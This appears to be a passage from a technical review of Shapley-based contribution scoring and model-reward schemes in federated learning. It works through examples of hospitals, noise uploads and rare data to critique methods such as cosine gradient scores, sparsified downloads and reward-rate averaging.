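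Another popular method, GTG-Shapley, reduces the number of tests. As Pejo and colleagues describe it, the server skips rounds in which the model barely improved, and stops going through a joining order once further participants would add very little. It also chooses the orders so that each participant appears equally often near the front, where most of the gains occur.

KhademSohi and colleagues use Owen's formula, in which every other participant joins a coalition with probability q. Their server picks Q evenly spaced values of q, draws random coalitions at each, and compares the worth of each coalition with and without the participant. The estimate is unbiased only as Q becomes large, although they call it unbiased without that condition. Their values of q are 1/Q, 2/Q and so on up to 1, which leaves out q = 0 and gives too much weight to large coalitions. In the three-hospital example,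 A adds 24 − 18q on average. With four values of q, A's estimate would average 12.75 instead of 15, however many coalitions the server drew. With two values it would average 10.5, below C's 12. Using the midpoint of each interval would make the average exactly 15.

KhademSohi and colleagues report up to 23% better final accuracy than competing methods with the same number of tests. Their server mostly chose high-scoring participants for training but sometimes picked participants at random. The result is good evidence that the scores help select participants, but weaker evidence that they are accurate enough for rewards, because a server can choose useful participants without knowing how much more one contributed than another.

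### Replacing the drop in loss

Kuznetsov and Wang also reconstruct coalitions from updates, but they don't measure worth by the drop in loss. In each round, the server trains the current model on its own validation data for the same number of steps as the participants. A coalition's worth depends on the distance d between its combined update and the server's:

$$v_t(S) = \frac{1}{1 + d^2/\sigma}$$

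Here σ is normally the squared length of the server's update. The worth is 1 if the two updates are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. (Other methods compare only the directions of updates.)

Suppose that, in the example of A and B, the server's update on its validation data moves w halfway towards 2 each round. In the first round, the server's update is +1. A's update of +2 and B's update of 0 are equally far from it, and their average equals it. The same happens in the second round, so A and B each score 0.5. The ordinary reconstruction gave A 4.875 and B −1.125 for the same updates.

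The total of 1 is unrelated to the 3.75 drop in loss. This measure scores participants on how close they keep the model to the path the server's own data would take, which makes sense for weighting updates, as Kuznetsov and Wang do. If the scores determine rewards, participants would have to agree that this path is the right standard and that overshooting it is as bad as falling short.

*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) again uses the drop in loss but calculates Shapley values for groups of participants. The server compresses each update to about a thousand numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It sorts the N participants into about √N groups with similar updates and estimates the groups' Shapley values from 50 joining orders. It then divides each group's value among its members according to how well their updates agree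 with the server's validation gradient, giving nothing to members whose updates point against it.

With 16 participants, the method took half a second, compared with 18,500 seconds for an exact calculation, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.985. The exact calculation enumerated combinations of uploaded updates, so the result shows that the method reproduces reconstructed scores, but not that either set of scores agrees with those from retraining. The correlation fell to 0.45 when all participants had similar data, because the groups were then arbitrary.

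The last step departs further from the Shapley value by making shares within a group grow exponentially with agreement. At the setting Cheng and colleagues use, a moderate difference in agreement of 0.25 gives one hospital about 148 times as much as another. This is meant to reward hospitals with rare and valuable cases. But the rewards could be badly wrong even if the ranking is right, because at ρ = 1 the hospital with the smaller share would receive a model worth less than 1% of the best one, although the two might have made similar contributions.

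### Scores that change between runs

Even an exact calculation from updates can give a participant very different scores when the training is repeated or the server combines updates differently. Geimer and colleagues studied this in over 20,000 training runs with 70 random seeds. They divided four image datasets among three or five participants, with dataset sizes ranging from very uneven to nearly equal. They compared eight ways of combining updates, including ordinary averaging, averaging with momentum, taking the median, and Krum, which Pejo and colleagues describe as keeping only the update closest to its neighbors.

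One participant's share of the total could differ by as much as 50 percentage points depending on how the updates were combined, and by up to 30 points between ordinary averaging and the alternatives. Geimer and colleagues argue that contributions should not change if the data, the model and the training objective stay the same. This claim is too strong, because a participant does contribute less if Krum discards its updates. The variation is still a practical problem, since participants would have reason to argue for whichever method favors them.

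Geimer and colleagues also compared the scores with each participant's share of the data. On CIFAR-10, when the datasets were very uneven in size, scores under ordinary averaging were much closer to these shares than an equal split would have been, but the largest error for any participant still averaged about 13 percentage points. When the datasets were nearly equal in size, the scores were further from the true shares than an equal split was, because noise in the scores outweighed the small differences between the shares.

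Pejo and colleagues used GTG-Shapley with five participants, ran each experiment ten times and reached a partly different conclusion. For most participants, they found no significant difference in scores between ordinary averaging and four alternatives. But the scores varied widely between runs, which makes such differences hard to detect with only ten. The average score was 0.2 by construction, and the standard deviation between runs was often 0.03 to 0.05 and sometimes as high as 0.1.

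In the same experiments, Pejo and colleagues checked the scores' accuracy by leaving the first participant's labels intact and randomly reassigning 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the other four participants' labels, respectively. Under ordinary averaging, the five participants' average scores were 0.203, 0.193, 0.197, 0.218 and 0.189, so the one with 75% random labels scored highest. In another test, a participant with 51% of the data scored 0.187 and one with 6% scored 0.198. Pejo and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect quality more than quantity, but the label test makes this hard to believe.

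GTG-Shapley's shortcuts may be partly responsible. Wang and colleagues, who used ordinary sampling of joining orders, had more success at finding participants with wrong labels. But their task was easier in one respect, because the server only had to rank the bad participants near the bottom, whereas setting model rewards requires a usable score for every participant.

One response to unstable scores is to average them over several training runs. In *FEDRANDOM*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) have the server randomly choose one of five ways of combining updates in each round. They repeat the whole training 30 times and average each participant's scores. They tested this in 324 scenarios, which combined four datasets, three degrees of unevenness, three amounts of local training and nine seeds. For comparison, they also ran the eight standard methods once each in every scenario and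 averaged those scores, for a total of over 12,000 training runs.

Scores from the random runs varied less than scores from the eight standard methods in 94% of scenarios, and their average was closer to the participants' shares of the data in 85%. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of methods rather than from randomness. The average for the standard methods includes Krum, which did much worse than the others in the 2024 study, while the random method uses only five of the better ones.

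Less variation also doesn't make the scores accurate. On CIFAR-10, with three participants whose datasets were nearly equal in size, the largest error in a participant's share still averaged about 27 percentage points. If dataset size were the correct measure of contribution, the server could count records instead of computing Shapley values.

The extra computation needed for averaging also weakens the original case for reconstruction. Thirty extra training runs are about enough to retrain every coalition among five participants, and over four times as many as three participants would require. Retrained scores would also vary with the random seed, so one run per coalition might not be enough. But for federations as small as the ones in these experiments, the server could use the same amount of computation to measure each coalition's performance directly.

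## Scoring updates by their direction: the cosine gradient Shapley value

Measuring a coalition's worth by the drop in loss requires test data, and the participants may not agree on any. Xu and colleagues instead measure it by how closely the direction of the coalition's combined update matches that of everyone's combined update. The server already has all the updates, so it needs no test data.

### Agreement as worth

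An update lists a change for every parameter, so it has a direction and a length, like an arrow. The cosine between two updates a and b compares only their directions:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

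In each round, the server rescales every participant's update to the same length Γ, which gives $u_i$. It combines a coalition's updates using weights $r_i$, so that $u_S=\sum_{i\in S} r_i u_i$, and the coalition's worth is

$$v(S)=\cos(u_S,u_N)$$

The cosine gradient Shapley value is a participant's Shapley value in this game.

The full coalition always has a worth of 1, because its update is compared with itself. The values therefore add up to 1 in every round, whether the model got better or worse. If every participant reversed its update, training would move the model in the wrong direction, but all the scores would stay the same.

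### The shortcut

An exact calculation still needs a cosine for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. Xu and colleagues' reward scheme uses a shortcut instead, the cosine between one participant's update and the total:

$$\psi_i=\cos(u_i,u_N)$$

This takes very little computation. With ten participants learning to recognise handwritten digits, it took about 5 seconds over the whole of training, while Shapley values based on validation accuracy took nearly 12,000 seconds. The server uses a running average of these scores to weight the updates and to decide how much of the total update each participant downloads.

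The shortcut is also v({i}), the participant's standalone worth in the cosine game. Sim and colleagues rejected standalone worth as a measure of contribution, but Xu and colleagues argue that in this game it is close enough to the Shapley value.

*Cost-TrustFL* (2025) also uses this cosine, computed for the last layer of the model, in what it calls a gradient-based Shapley approximation. It sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by the length of the update.

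Three claims about the method are easy to confuse: that the Shapley value of the cosine game satisfies the axioms, that the shortcut approximates this value, and that the game measures how useful a participant is. Rewards depend most on the third, and neither of the others implies it.

### What the axioms guarantee here

The Shapley value satisfies its axioms for any table of worths, including this one. In their supplement, Xu and colleagues list the null player axiom, symmetry, strict desirability and two monotonicity conditions. They argue that monotonicity encourages participants to upload better updates, because a participant's Shapley value can't fall if the worths of the coalitions that include it rise and all other worths stay the same.

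But this situation hardly ever arises in the cosine game. When participant i changes its update, it also changes the total that the server compares every coalition with. The worths of coalitions without i therefore change too, so the condition doesn't apply. A participant that improves its update could score lower if the improvement moves the update further from the others' updates.

### The error bound

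To see how the shortcut relates to the exact value, consider what happens when participant i joins coalition S. The combined update becomes $u_S+r_iu_i$, and a little algebra splits the marginal contribution into two parts:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\frac{r_i\Gamma}{\|u_{S\cup\{i\}}\|}\,\psi_i+\left(\frac{\|u_S\|}{\|u_{S\cup\{i\}}\|}-1\right)v(S)$$

The first part is the shortcut score times a scaling factor. The second depends on how much the length of the coalition's update changes when i joins. Averaging over all joining orders gives $\phi_i=L_i\psi_i+E_i$, where $L_i$ is the average scaling factor and $E_i$ is the error. Xu and colleagues' theorem gives the bound $E_i\leq I\Gamma^2$ if the inner product of each $u_i$ with $u_N$ is at least 1/I in absolute value.

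Their proof also assumes that updates don't nearly cancel out, so a coalition's combined update is never shorter than the weighted update of any single member. Xu and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because participants calculate their gradients from random batches of data and the gradients have very many dimensions. Finally, the proof assumes that $L_i$ is about the same for everyone, in which case it disappears when the server rescales the scores to add up to 1.

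The theorem doesn't show that the error is small. Neither $u_i$ nor $u_N$ is longer than Γ, so their inner product is at most Γ². Therefore 1/I is also at most Γ², and the bound IΓ² is at least 1. The assumption about cancellation alone already keeps the error below 1. Cosines don't depend on length, so changing Γ changes neither the exact value nor the shortcut, and the error doesn't fall quadratically as Γ gets smaller, as Xu and colleagues say it does. Halving Γ makes the inner products four times smaller, so I must be four times larger and the bound stays the same.

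The argument for similar scaling factors has the same kind of problem. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between two participants' factors and say that the bound shrinks quickly as more participants join, because each coalition has less weight. But the number of coalitions also grows. The coefficients in their formula add up to n/2 for n participants, so the bound gets larger.

They also tested the shortcut on random vectors, where it was both faster and more accurate than estimating the Shapley value from sampled joining orders. However, random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, which makes the participants almost interchangeable, so giving everyone the same score would also have done well on this test. How well the shortcut works in real training depends on the updates participants send.

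### The case for agreement

Agreement should track usefulness, because a small step along participant i's update lowers the participants' common loss at a rate that depends on the angle between the update and the direction in which that loss falls fastest. If the total update points exactly in that direction, the shortcut scores are proportional to how fast each participant's own update would lower the loss. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that when participants' updates are more similar in direction, the loss falls further and the model generalizes better. This finding concerns the group as a whole, so it doesn't imply that the participant who agrees least contributes least.

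Agreement detects bad data well when the participants otherwise have similar data. Xu and colleagues gave each of five participants 600 images of handwritten digits and randomly corrupted some of the labels.

| Corrupted labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.342 |
| none | 0.331 |
| 20% | 0.194 |
| 40% | 0.088 |
| 60% | 0.043 |

Reversed updates are even easier to detect, because their cosine similarity to the updates of an honest majority is negative. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025), a score that compares gradient directions consistently gave the lowest rank to a participant who reversed its updates, whichever robust method the server used to combine all participants' updates.

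### One participant uploads noise

Random noise is a harder test than reversed updates. Suppose five participants have equal weight. Four are honest and upload the same direction, and the fifth uploads noise orthogonal to it. The total is four parts honest update and one part noise, so its length is √17 times that of a single update.

| Honest members | Worth without the noise | Worth with the noise | What the noise adds |
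|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.857 | −0.113 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 1 | 0.030 |

In a random joining order, the noise is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 honest participants. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, about 0.039. The honest participants share the rest equally and get 0.240 each.

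The shortcut gives each honest participant 0.970 (23.5% of the total) and the noise participant 0.243 (5.9%). The ranking is right, but the noise participant's share is about 50% larger than under the exact value. If rewards were proportional to these scores, that participant would receive a model worth 25% of the best one, compared with 16% under the exact value.

The error term in the theorem isn't small here either. For an honest participant it is −0.24, as large in magnitude as the value. The shares are fairly close only because the error lowers everyone's value.

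Random noise is useless for training, but it isn't a null player, so the null player axiom doesn't guarantee that it gets nothing. Xu and colleagues suggest that the axiom deters participants from uploading random gradients, since a random vector with many dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any real gradient. This is true of another participant's gradient, but the server compares the noise with a total that includes the noise itself, so the noise has a positive worth alone.

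Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, call this self-inclusion bias. They give a formula for the score of a noise update δ when the server averages K updates with equal weights:

$$\cos(\delta,\bar\delta)\approx\frac{\|\delta\|}{K\,\|\bar\delta\|}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average of the updates. The formula matched the measured scores to within 4% in all 11 rounds they checked.

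The bias is negligible in a large federation whose members agree. If 99 honest participants upload updates that point in the same direction, a participant uploading noise would get about 0.01% of the total under the shortcut. The bias matters more when there are only a few participants, as in a group of hospitals, or when honest participants disagree.

### When honest updates disagree

If the honest updates are orthogonal to each other as well as to the noise, the five participants are interchangeable, and each gets 20% under both the exact value and the shortcut. These directions alone are not enough to identify which of the five uploaded noise.

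Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose there are h honest participants and the cosine between any two of their updates is c. With equal weights, the ratio of an honest participant's shortcut score to the noise's score is

$$1+(h-1)\,c$$

With four honest participants, the ratio is 4 if they agree completely, 1.3 if c is 0.1, and 1 if c is 0.

Near-orthogonal updates are realistic. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the average cosine between participants' updates on several tasks and found that it came close to zero after a few rounds of federated averaging. Even a small positive cosine helps distinguish honest participants from noise if there are enough honest participants. If c is 0.02, an honest participant scores about twice as much as noise when there are 50 honest participants, but only 6% more when there are four.

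The average cosine was much larger when participants uploaded a single gradient per round instead of training for several steps. Xu and colleagues' formulas assume a single gradient, so their method may work better in the form they describe than with ordinary federated averaging. But participants would then have to communicate after every step, which federated averaging is designed to avoid.

Sendros and colleagues found that participants who uploaded random noise came to score higher than honest ones. In their experiment, 30 participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits over 20 rounds, with ten taking part in each. Two of the 30 uploaded noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, the honest participants' average score fell from 72.1 in the first five rounds to 28.0 in the last five, while the noise uploaders' average rose from 6.1 to 48.8. As the model improved, the honest updates got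 shorter but the noise stayed the same length, so it made up more of the total.

Xu and colleagues' rescaling prevents a participant from gaining in this way by uploading a longer update. Noise can still score as much as honest updates that are orthogonal to each other, but it can't score more than honest updates do on average unless the honest updates tend to conflict with each other. *Cost-TrustFL* multiplies the cosine by the update's length, so length affects the score again. By Sendros and colleagues' formula, doubling the noise's length would then roughly quadruple its score, as long as the noise doesn't dominate the total.

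As one remedy, Sendros and colleagues suggest comparing each participant's update with the total of the others. In the first example, the noise would then score 0 and each honest participant about 0.95. But if the honest updates were orthogonal to each other, everyone would score 0. The remedy removes the bias, but it can't distinguish honest updates from noise when their directions give no way to tell them apart.

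### Giving low scorers less weight

Xu and colleagues' scheme has a defence that builds up over many rounds. After each round, a participant's new weight is 95% of its old weight plus 5% of its latest score, and the server then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Low scorers' weights gradually shrink, so their updates make up less of the total and their scores fall further.

This works well when the honest participants agree. In the example with four identical updates and one of noise, the noise's weight falls from 20% to about 5% after ten rounds and about 1% after twenty. Xu and colleagues trained their digit models for 60 rounds, so a participant that uploaded noise throughout would end up with very little weight.

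Reweighting participants by their scores doesn't help when all the updates are orthogonal. Each participant's score is then proportional to its current weight, so the weights stay the same after rescaling. For example, a participant that sends only noise and starts with 20% of the weight keeps that 20%.

Unequal weights also make the shortcut less accurate. The scaling factor $L_i$ depends on participant i's weight, but Xu and colleagues leave out the weights when they argue that the factors are similar. When some participants have much less weight than others, rescaling the scores no longer removes the difference.

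### Rare but valuable data

The calculation would be the same if the fifth participant's update were useful instead of noise. For example, the update could come from a hospital that treats a rare disease, whose records change parts of the model that the other four hospitals' records barely affect. Its exact value would still be 0.039, and its weight would still fall from 20% to about 5% in ten rounds. The defence against noise would therefore remove the data that only this hospital can supply.

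Suppose cases of the rare disease make up half of the test set. Any one of the four similar hospitals can raise accuracy by 20 points, but all four together raise it no further. The fifth hospital adds another 20 points to any coalition. If worth is measured by accuracy, the fifth hospital's Shapley value is 20 and the others get 5 each. If the rare cases count for less, so that the fifth hospital adds only 4 points and the other four together add 36, its value is 4 and the others get 9 each. Its share of the credit is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, whereas the cosine game gives it 3.9% in both.

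Hospitals A, B and C have the same problem on a smaller scale. If A and B upload updates in the same direction and C's is orthogonal to theirs, C gets 20% of the credit under the shortcut, compared with 29% when we measure worth by accuracy. With rewards proportional to scores, C's model would be worth 21 points instead of 33.6.

Xu and colleagues' theorem excludes updates that are orthogonal to the total. They take orthogonality as a sign that an update's quality is "not high enough" and say that the condition encourages participants to upload better ones. This assumes that agreement with the total indicates quality, which is what needs to be shown. The method doesn't really avoid choosing a test set, since the participants' own updates in effect determine what counts as an improvement, and four similar hospitals have more influence on that than one that differs from them.

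*Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the term Mavericks for participants that are the only holders of some class of data. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, tested several methods on two image datasets in which some classes were rare or held by only one participant. With Xu and colleagues' method, accuracy on the rare classes was 0% on both datasets, while averaging with equal weights reached 82% on pictures of clothing and 40% on CIFAR-10.

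The zeros may partly result from the unequal downloads in Xu and colleagues' method, not only from its scores. But Ukaye and colleagues also tested the scores directly by using them to find a free rider, here meaning a participant with little to add beyond what the others already had. They measured how often the free rider scored below another participant, so guessing would give 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the result for the cosine scores fell from 0.96 without a Maverick to 0.08 with one, which means that the free rider then usually scored higher than the others. On the clothing pictures, it fell from 1.00 to 0.79.

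Cosine scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.355 with exact Shapley values in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with 16 participants, and they were little better than guessing at identifying participants with rare, valuable data. These figures need some caution because the same table lists an identical correlation for a different dataset with 500 participants. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used real health records to predict pancreatic cancer, treating each US state as a participant. The cosine scores tracked the accuracy of the states' standalone models less closely than the states' shares of the data did.

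### Other ways to value rare data

Going back to test data doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and Hong, 2021) argues from theory and simulations that the Shapley value itself underestimates Mavericks. Huang, Chen and Hong propose choosing participants by how much their data differ from everyone's, and choosing Mavericks more often when the model would benefit from improving on rare classes. This made training converge at least 26.9% faster than the alternatives they tested, but it doesn't determine how much credit the chosen participants deserve.

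Some methods keep the Shapley value but change what the test data emphasize. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* calculates a separate value for each class and accounts for how difficult the class is. *SI-ChainFL* (2026), a system for sharing high-speed rail data, forms subsets of its validation set that each contain every example of a rare event but only a fixed proportion of the ordinary examples. It then calculates individual Shapley values for the participants who matter most for the rare events and treats the rest as a single participant.

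Cheng and colleagues compare updates with the server's validation gradient, which removes the self-inclusion bias. A hospital with rare cases can then score well despite an update that differs from the majority's, but only if the validation set contains enough of those cases. The participants also have to agree on test data again, a step the cosine method was meant to avoid.

The method of Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues needs no test data. The server starts with random images and adjusts them until a participant's model gives as high a score as possible for a chosen class. A model trained on many examples of the class should reach a higher score than one trained on few. The server subtracts a baseline taken from the shared model, divides the credit for each class among the participants, and averages each participant's shares over all the classes. If there are ten classes and only one hospital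 has examples of one of them, that hospital should get nearly all the credit for that class, which is about a tenth of the total, however many other hospitals there are.

In the same test, this method reached 91% accuracy on the rare classes for the clothing pictures and 61% for CIFAR-10. It also found the free rider every time, with or without a Maverick. These are large improvements, but Ukaye and colleagues tested only five or six participants and assumed that none would try to manipulate the scores. A participant could presumably train its model to be very confident about a class for which it has little data. The method applies only to models that sort examples into classes, and it gives every class equal credit, so a consortium that cares more about some diseases than others would need to choose its own weights.

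A second method without test data, from *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026), scores an update by how evenly its changes to the model's final layer are spread over the classes. A participant with data on many classes gets a high score even if its update points away from the average, which fixes one weakness of the cosine. But the method rewards breadth instead of rarity, so a hospital with cases of only one rare disease would get a low score. Random noise would get nearly the highest possible score, because it spreads evenly over all the classes. A fuller version of the method combines the spread with a cosine calculated separately for each class. This should lower the noise's score, but it again favors participants whose updates point in a similar direction to the total.

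## Giving each participant a model of the intended quality

Suppose the power rule gives hospital C a target of 33.6 points, while A and B should receive the joint model, worth 42. Sending C a worse model when training ends wouldn't limit it to that target, because in ordinary federated learning C already has a recent copy of the joint model.

The server can avoid this in two ways. It can send the hospitals different updates from the first round onwards, as Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do, so that C never holds the best model. It can also hide the model while the hospitals train it and release only part of it to C at the end, which is the main proposal of Tastan and colleagues.

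### Sending only the largest changes

Xu and colleagues call their method sparsifying, which means setting some entries of an update to zero. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It combines the participants' rescaled updates into the total update, $u_N$.
2. It revises each participant's running cosine score, $r_i$. The scores add up to 1.
3. It calculates how many entries of the total update each participant may have. If the model has D parameters, participant i gets

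$$q_i=\left\lfloor D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}\right\rfloor$$

4. It sends participant i the $q_i$ largest entries of $u_N$, ignoring their signs, with zeros everywhere else. The participant adds this to its own model.

The function tanh is nearly equal to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large. The factor β controls how quickly it levels off. The highest scorer in a round gets the whole update, and a participant with a negative score gets nothing.

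Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with the five digit-recognition participants described earlier. The third column of the table gives the average share of entries that the server withheld when β = 1. The last three columns give the results of applying the formula to the average scores.

| Corrupted labels | Average score | Withheld in training | Formula, β = 1 | Formula, β = 2 | Formula, β = 10 |
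|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.342 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| none | 0.331 | 3.5% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% | 42% | 38% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% | 73% | 71% | 29% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% | 87% | 86% | 59% |

The measured shares differ from those the formula gives because the scores changed during training. Even the best participant missed 1.1% of the entries on average, so it can't have ranked first in every round. No participant ended up with exactly the server's model, and the scheme fell slightly short of weak efficiency.

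Xu and colleagues call β the degree of altruism. With an infinite β, everyone downloads the whole update, as in ordinary federated learning. They recommend values between 1 and 2, but with these scores the difference between 1 and 2 is tiny. The scores add up to 1, so with five participants they average 0.2, and tanh is almost a straight line in that region. To guarantee everyone at least a share c of the entries when no score falls below r, Xu and colleagues derive the condition

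$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{2r}\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c}$$

If the lowest score is 0.043, β must be about 12.8 to guarantee half of the entries. But Xu and colleagues report that the weakest of ten participants ended with a lower training loss as β rose from 1 to 2, so small differences in each round may add up.

### Half of the entries can be most of the model

The share of entries a participant receives doesn't determine how good its model is. Suppose a model has two parameters, which start at distances of 4 and 1 from their best values, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances. In each round the server moves both parameters halfway to their best values. The first parameter's change is always larger, so a participant that gets half of the entries gets every change to the first parameter and none to the second. Its loss falls from 17 to 1, while the server's falls from 17 to 0, so it gets 94%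 of the improvement from half of the entries.

If the parameters start at distances of 4 and 3.9 instead, the participant still gets only the changes to the first parameter. Its loss falls from 31.2 to 15.2, which is 51% of the improvement. In the earlier case it got nearly all of the improvement, although the formula withheld the same share.

The example also shows that the server never makes up for the changes it withholds. A parameter that needs many small changes can stay at its starting value throughout training, because each change is too small to be among the largest.

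The scheme also doesn't guarantee that a participant's model will be at least as good as one it could train alone. A participant's own update reaches its model only as part of the total update, and the server may withhold most of that. The participant with 60% corrupted labels, for example, received only 17% of each total update on average.

### What the theorem on sparsified downloads proves

Xu and colleagues give a theorem to support the method. Suppose that participant $i$ scores at least as high as participant $j$, and that the server's model is close to a point where the loss is flat. Suppose also that in the previous round, $i$'s model was closer to the server's than $j$'s was by a certain margin, with distance measured over all the parameters. Under some further conditions on the loss, $i$'s model then has a training loss no higher than $j$'s.

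So the theorem shows only that if the better contributor is already ahead, it stays ahead for one more round. It doesn't show how a better contributor gets ahead.

The first of the proof's two steps is to show that i's model is still closer after the round. Xu and colleagues bound the change in the distance $\delta_i$ by the length of the update that i receives. But the server's model also moves, by the total update, so $\delta_i$ can change by as much as the length of the part that i doesn't receive. Their inequality wrongly implies that a participant that receives nothing can never fall further behind. This is easy to fix by making the margin twice the length of the part that j doesn't receive, instead of twice the length of the part that i receives.

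The second step goes from distance to loss, and its problem is harder to fix. It uses two numbers that describe how sharply the loss curves. L is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction, and μ is a lower limit. If the loss is exactly flat at the server's model w, then

$$F(w_i) \leq F(w) + \tfrac{L}{2}\delta_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(w_j) \geq F(w) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\delta_j^2$$

To conclude that i's loss is no higher than j's, we need $L\delta_i^2 \leq \mu\delta_j^2$. Xu and colleagues get this from $\delta_i \leq \delta_j$ by assuming that L ≤ μ. But μ and L are the lower and upper limits on the loss's curvature, so μ ≤ L always holds, and the assumption can be true only when they are equal. The loss must then have the same curvature in every direction, which makes it obvious that a model closer to the minimum has a lower loss.

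The conclusion can fail when the curvature is unequal. Let the loss be $100x^2 + y^2$, with the server's model at the minimum. A participant whose model is off by 1 in x has a loss of 100, and one whose model is off by 5 in y has a loss of 25. The first is five times closer to the server's model but has four times the loss. We could drop the assumption by requiring j to be farther away than i by a factor of $\sqrt{L/\mu}$, which is 10 in this example. But the loss of a neural network usually curves far more in some directions than in others, and it isn't bowl-shaped overall, so we could learn little about the models in the experiments even from the repaired theorem.

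The remaining evidence is experimental. In the five-participant case, the models of participants with more corrupted labels ended up farther from the server's model and had higher training losses. So the method can put participants in the right order, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Averaging over some of the other participants

The updates in a round form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each parameter. Xu and colleagues hide some columns from low contributors. Wu and colleagues hide some rows instead, so a low contributor gets changes to every parameter, averaged over fewer participants.

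Let $p_i$ be participant i's contribution by whatever measure the federation has chosen, and let $p_{ceil}$ be a fixed ceiling. Each round works as follows:

1. The server calculates the participant's reward rate, $\gamma_i = \min\{(p_i/p_{ceil})^{1-\kappa},\,1\}$, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the server chooses.
2. It picks a share $\gamma_i$ of the other participants at random, rounding the number up.
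3. It averages their updates with participant i's own and sends i the result, which i adds to its model.

Suppose there are ten other participants, and i contributes a quarter of the ceiling. With κ = 0.5, the reward rate is $0.25^{0.5} = 0.5$, so i receives its own update and, on average, five others. With κ = 0 it would receive three others, with κ = 0.8 eight, and with κ = 1 all ten.

This formula has the same form as the power rule, with 1 − κ in place of ρ, but it sets the share of updates that go into the model rather than the model's worth. If the participants have similar data, an average of six updates is just noisier than an average of eleven. The server also draws a new sample every round, so with a rate of 0.5, i has a 99.9% chance of receiving any given participant's update at least once in ten rounds. Tastan and colleagues object that a low contributor may therefore still get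 high-quality updates from the best contributors.

The other difference from the power rule is the fixed ceiling. Wu and colleagues first considered comparing each participant with the highest contributor, but found that this can lead everyone to contribute very little. Suppose that ten identical hospitals care only about the total number of records behind their model, and that each would collect 1,000 records if it worked alone. If each contributes 100, they all tie as the highest contributor and receive the model trained on all 1,000 records. A hospital that collected more would gain only the value of its own extra records. With 1,000 already in the pool, those aren't worth collecting, so all ten hospitals end up with a model that any one of them could have made alone.

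The power rule has this weakness too, because it also divides by the largest contribution. A fixed ceiling removes the weakness, but participants above the ceiling gain no further access by contributing more. If everyone is well below it, nobody receives the average of all the updates. Wu and colleagues have in effect given up weak efficiency to preserve the incentive to contribute.

### How weak models spread

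Participants now hold different models, and each calculates its next update from its own model. A participant that contributes little starts from a worse model, so its update fits the others' models less well. The server mixes that update into what it sends the other participants. Wu and colleagues call this error propagation.

It appears in their bound on how far participant i's loss can be from the best possible loss. Let $\gamma'_i$ be the share of all N updates, including its own, that participant i's average contains. If these shares stay constant, part of the bound is proportional to

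$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma'_m}+\frac{1}{\gamma'_i}-2\right)$$

Suppose ten of eleven participants contribute at the ceiling and the last one gets the average of six updates. The expression is about 0.91 for the low contributor and about 0.08 for each of the others. The low contributor has a much worse guarantee, as intended, but the others' term isn't zero even though they receive every update. This part of the bound doesn't shrink with more rounds of training unless everyone contributes at the ceiling.

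A bound that stays above zero doesn't prove that the models stay away from the best one, but Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this does happen. In one test, even the highest contributor's model improved more slowly than under ordinary federated averaging and settled at a lower accuracy. Giving others worse models can therefore make the top contributor's model worse too. The reward rules don't account for this, because they treat v(N) as fixed however the server divides up the rewards.

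The proof also has a gap, because it treats each participant's sample as a random draw from all the updates, so that everyone receives the same update on average. In fact, the server always includes the participant's own update. In the example with ten others, i's own update has a weight of 1/6 in every round, while each other participant's update is included only half the time and so has an average weight of 1/12. The model is therefore biased towards i's own data, and this bias is larger for participants who contribute less. It makes no difference if all the data are similar, but if they are uneven, low contributors get models that are both noisier and more specialised in their own patients. The bound covers only the noise.

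### The recovery step and the common optimum

To stop errors from building up, Wu and colleagues add a random recovery step. In each round, every participant has a probability q of receiving a complete reference model instead of its usual update, regardless of its contribution. They recommend q = 0.01 and a reference model built with the highest reward rate in the federation.

With this step, they prove that all participants' models converge to the same optimum as training continues, again for bowl-shaped losses. A participant's model can drift away from the reference model only since its last recovery, which was about 100 rounds ago on average if q is 0.01. The learning rate shrinks towards zero over time, so 100 late rounds move the model much less than 100 early ones, and the largest possible distance between the two models also shrinks to zero. This reasoning holds even if a model leans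 towards its owner's data, so the conclusion holds despite the gap in the proof.

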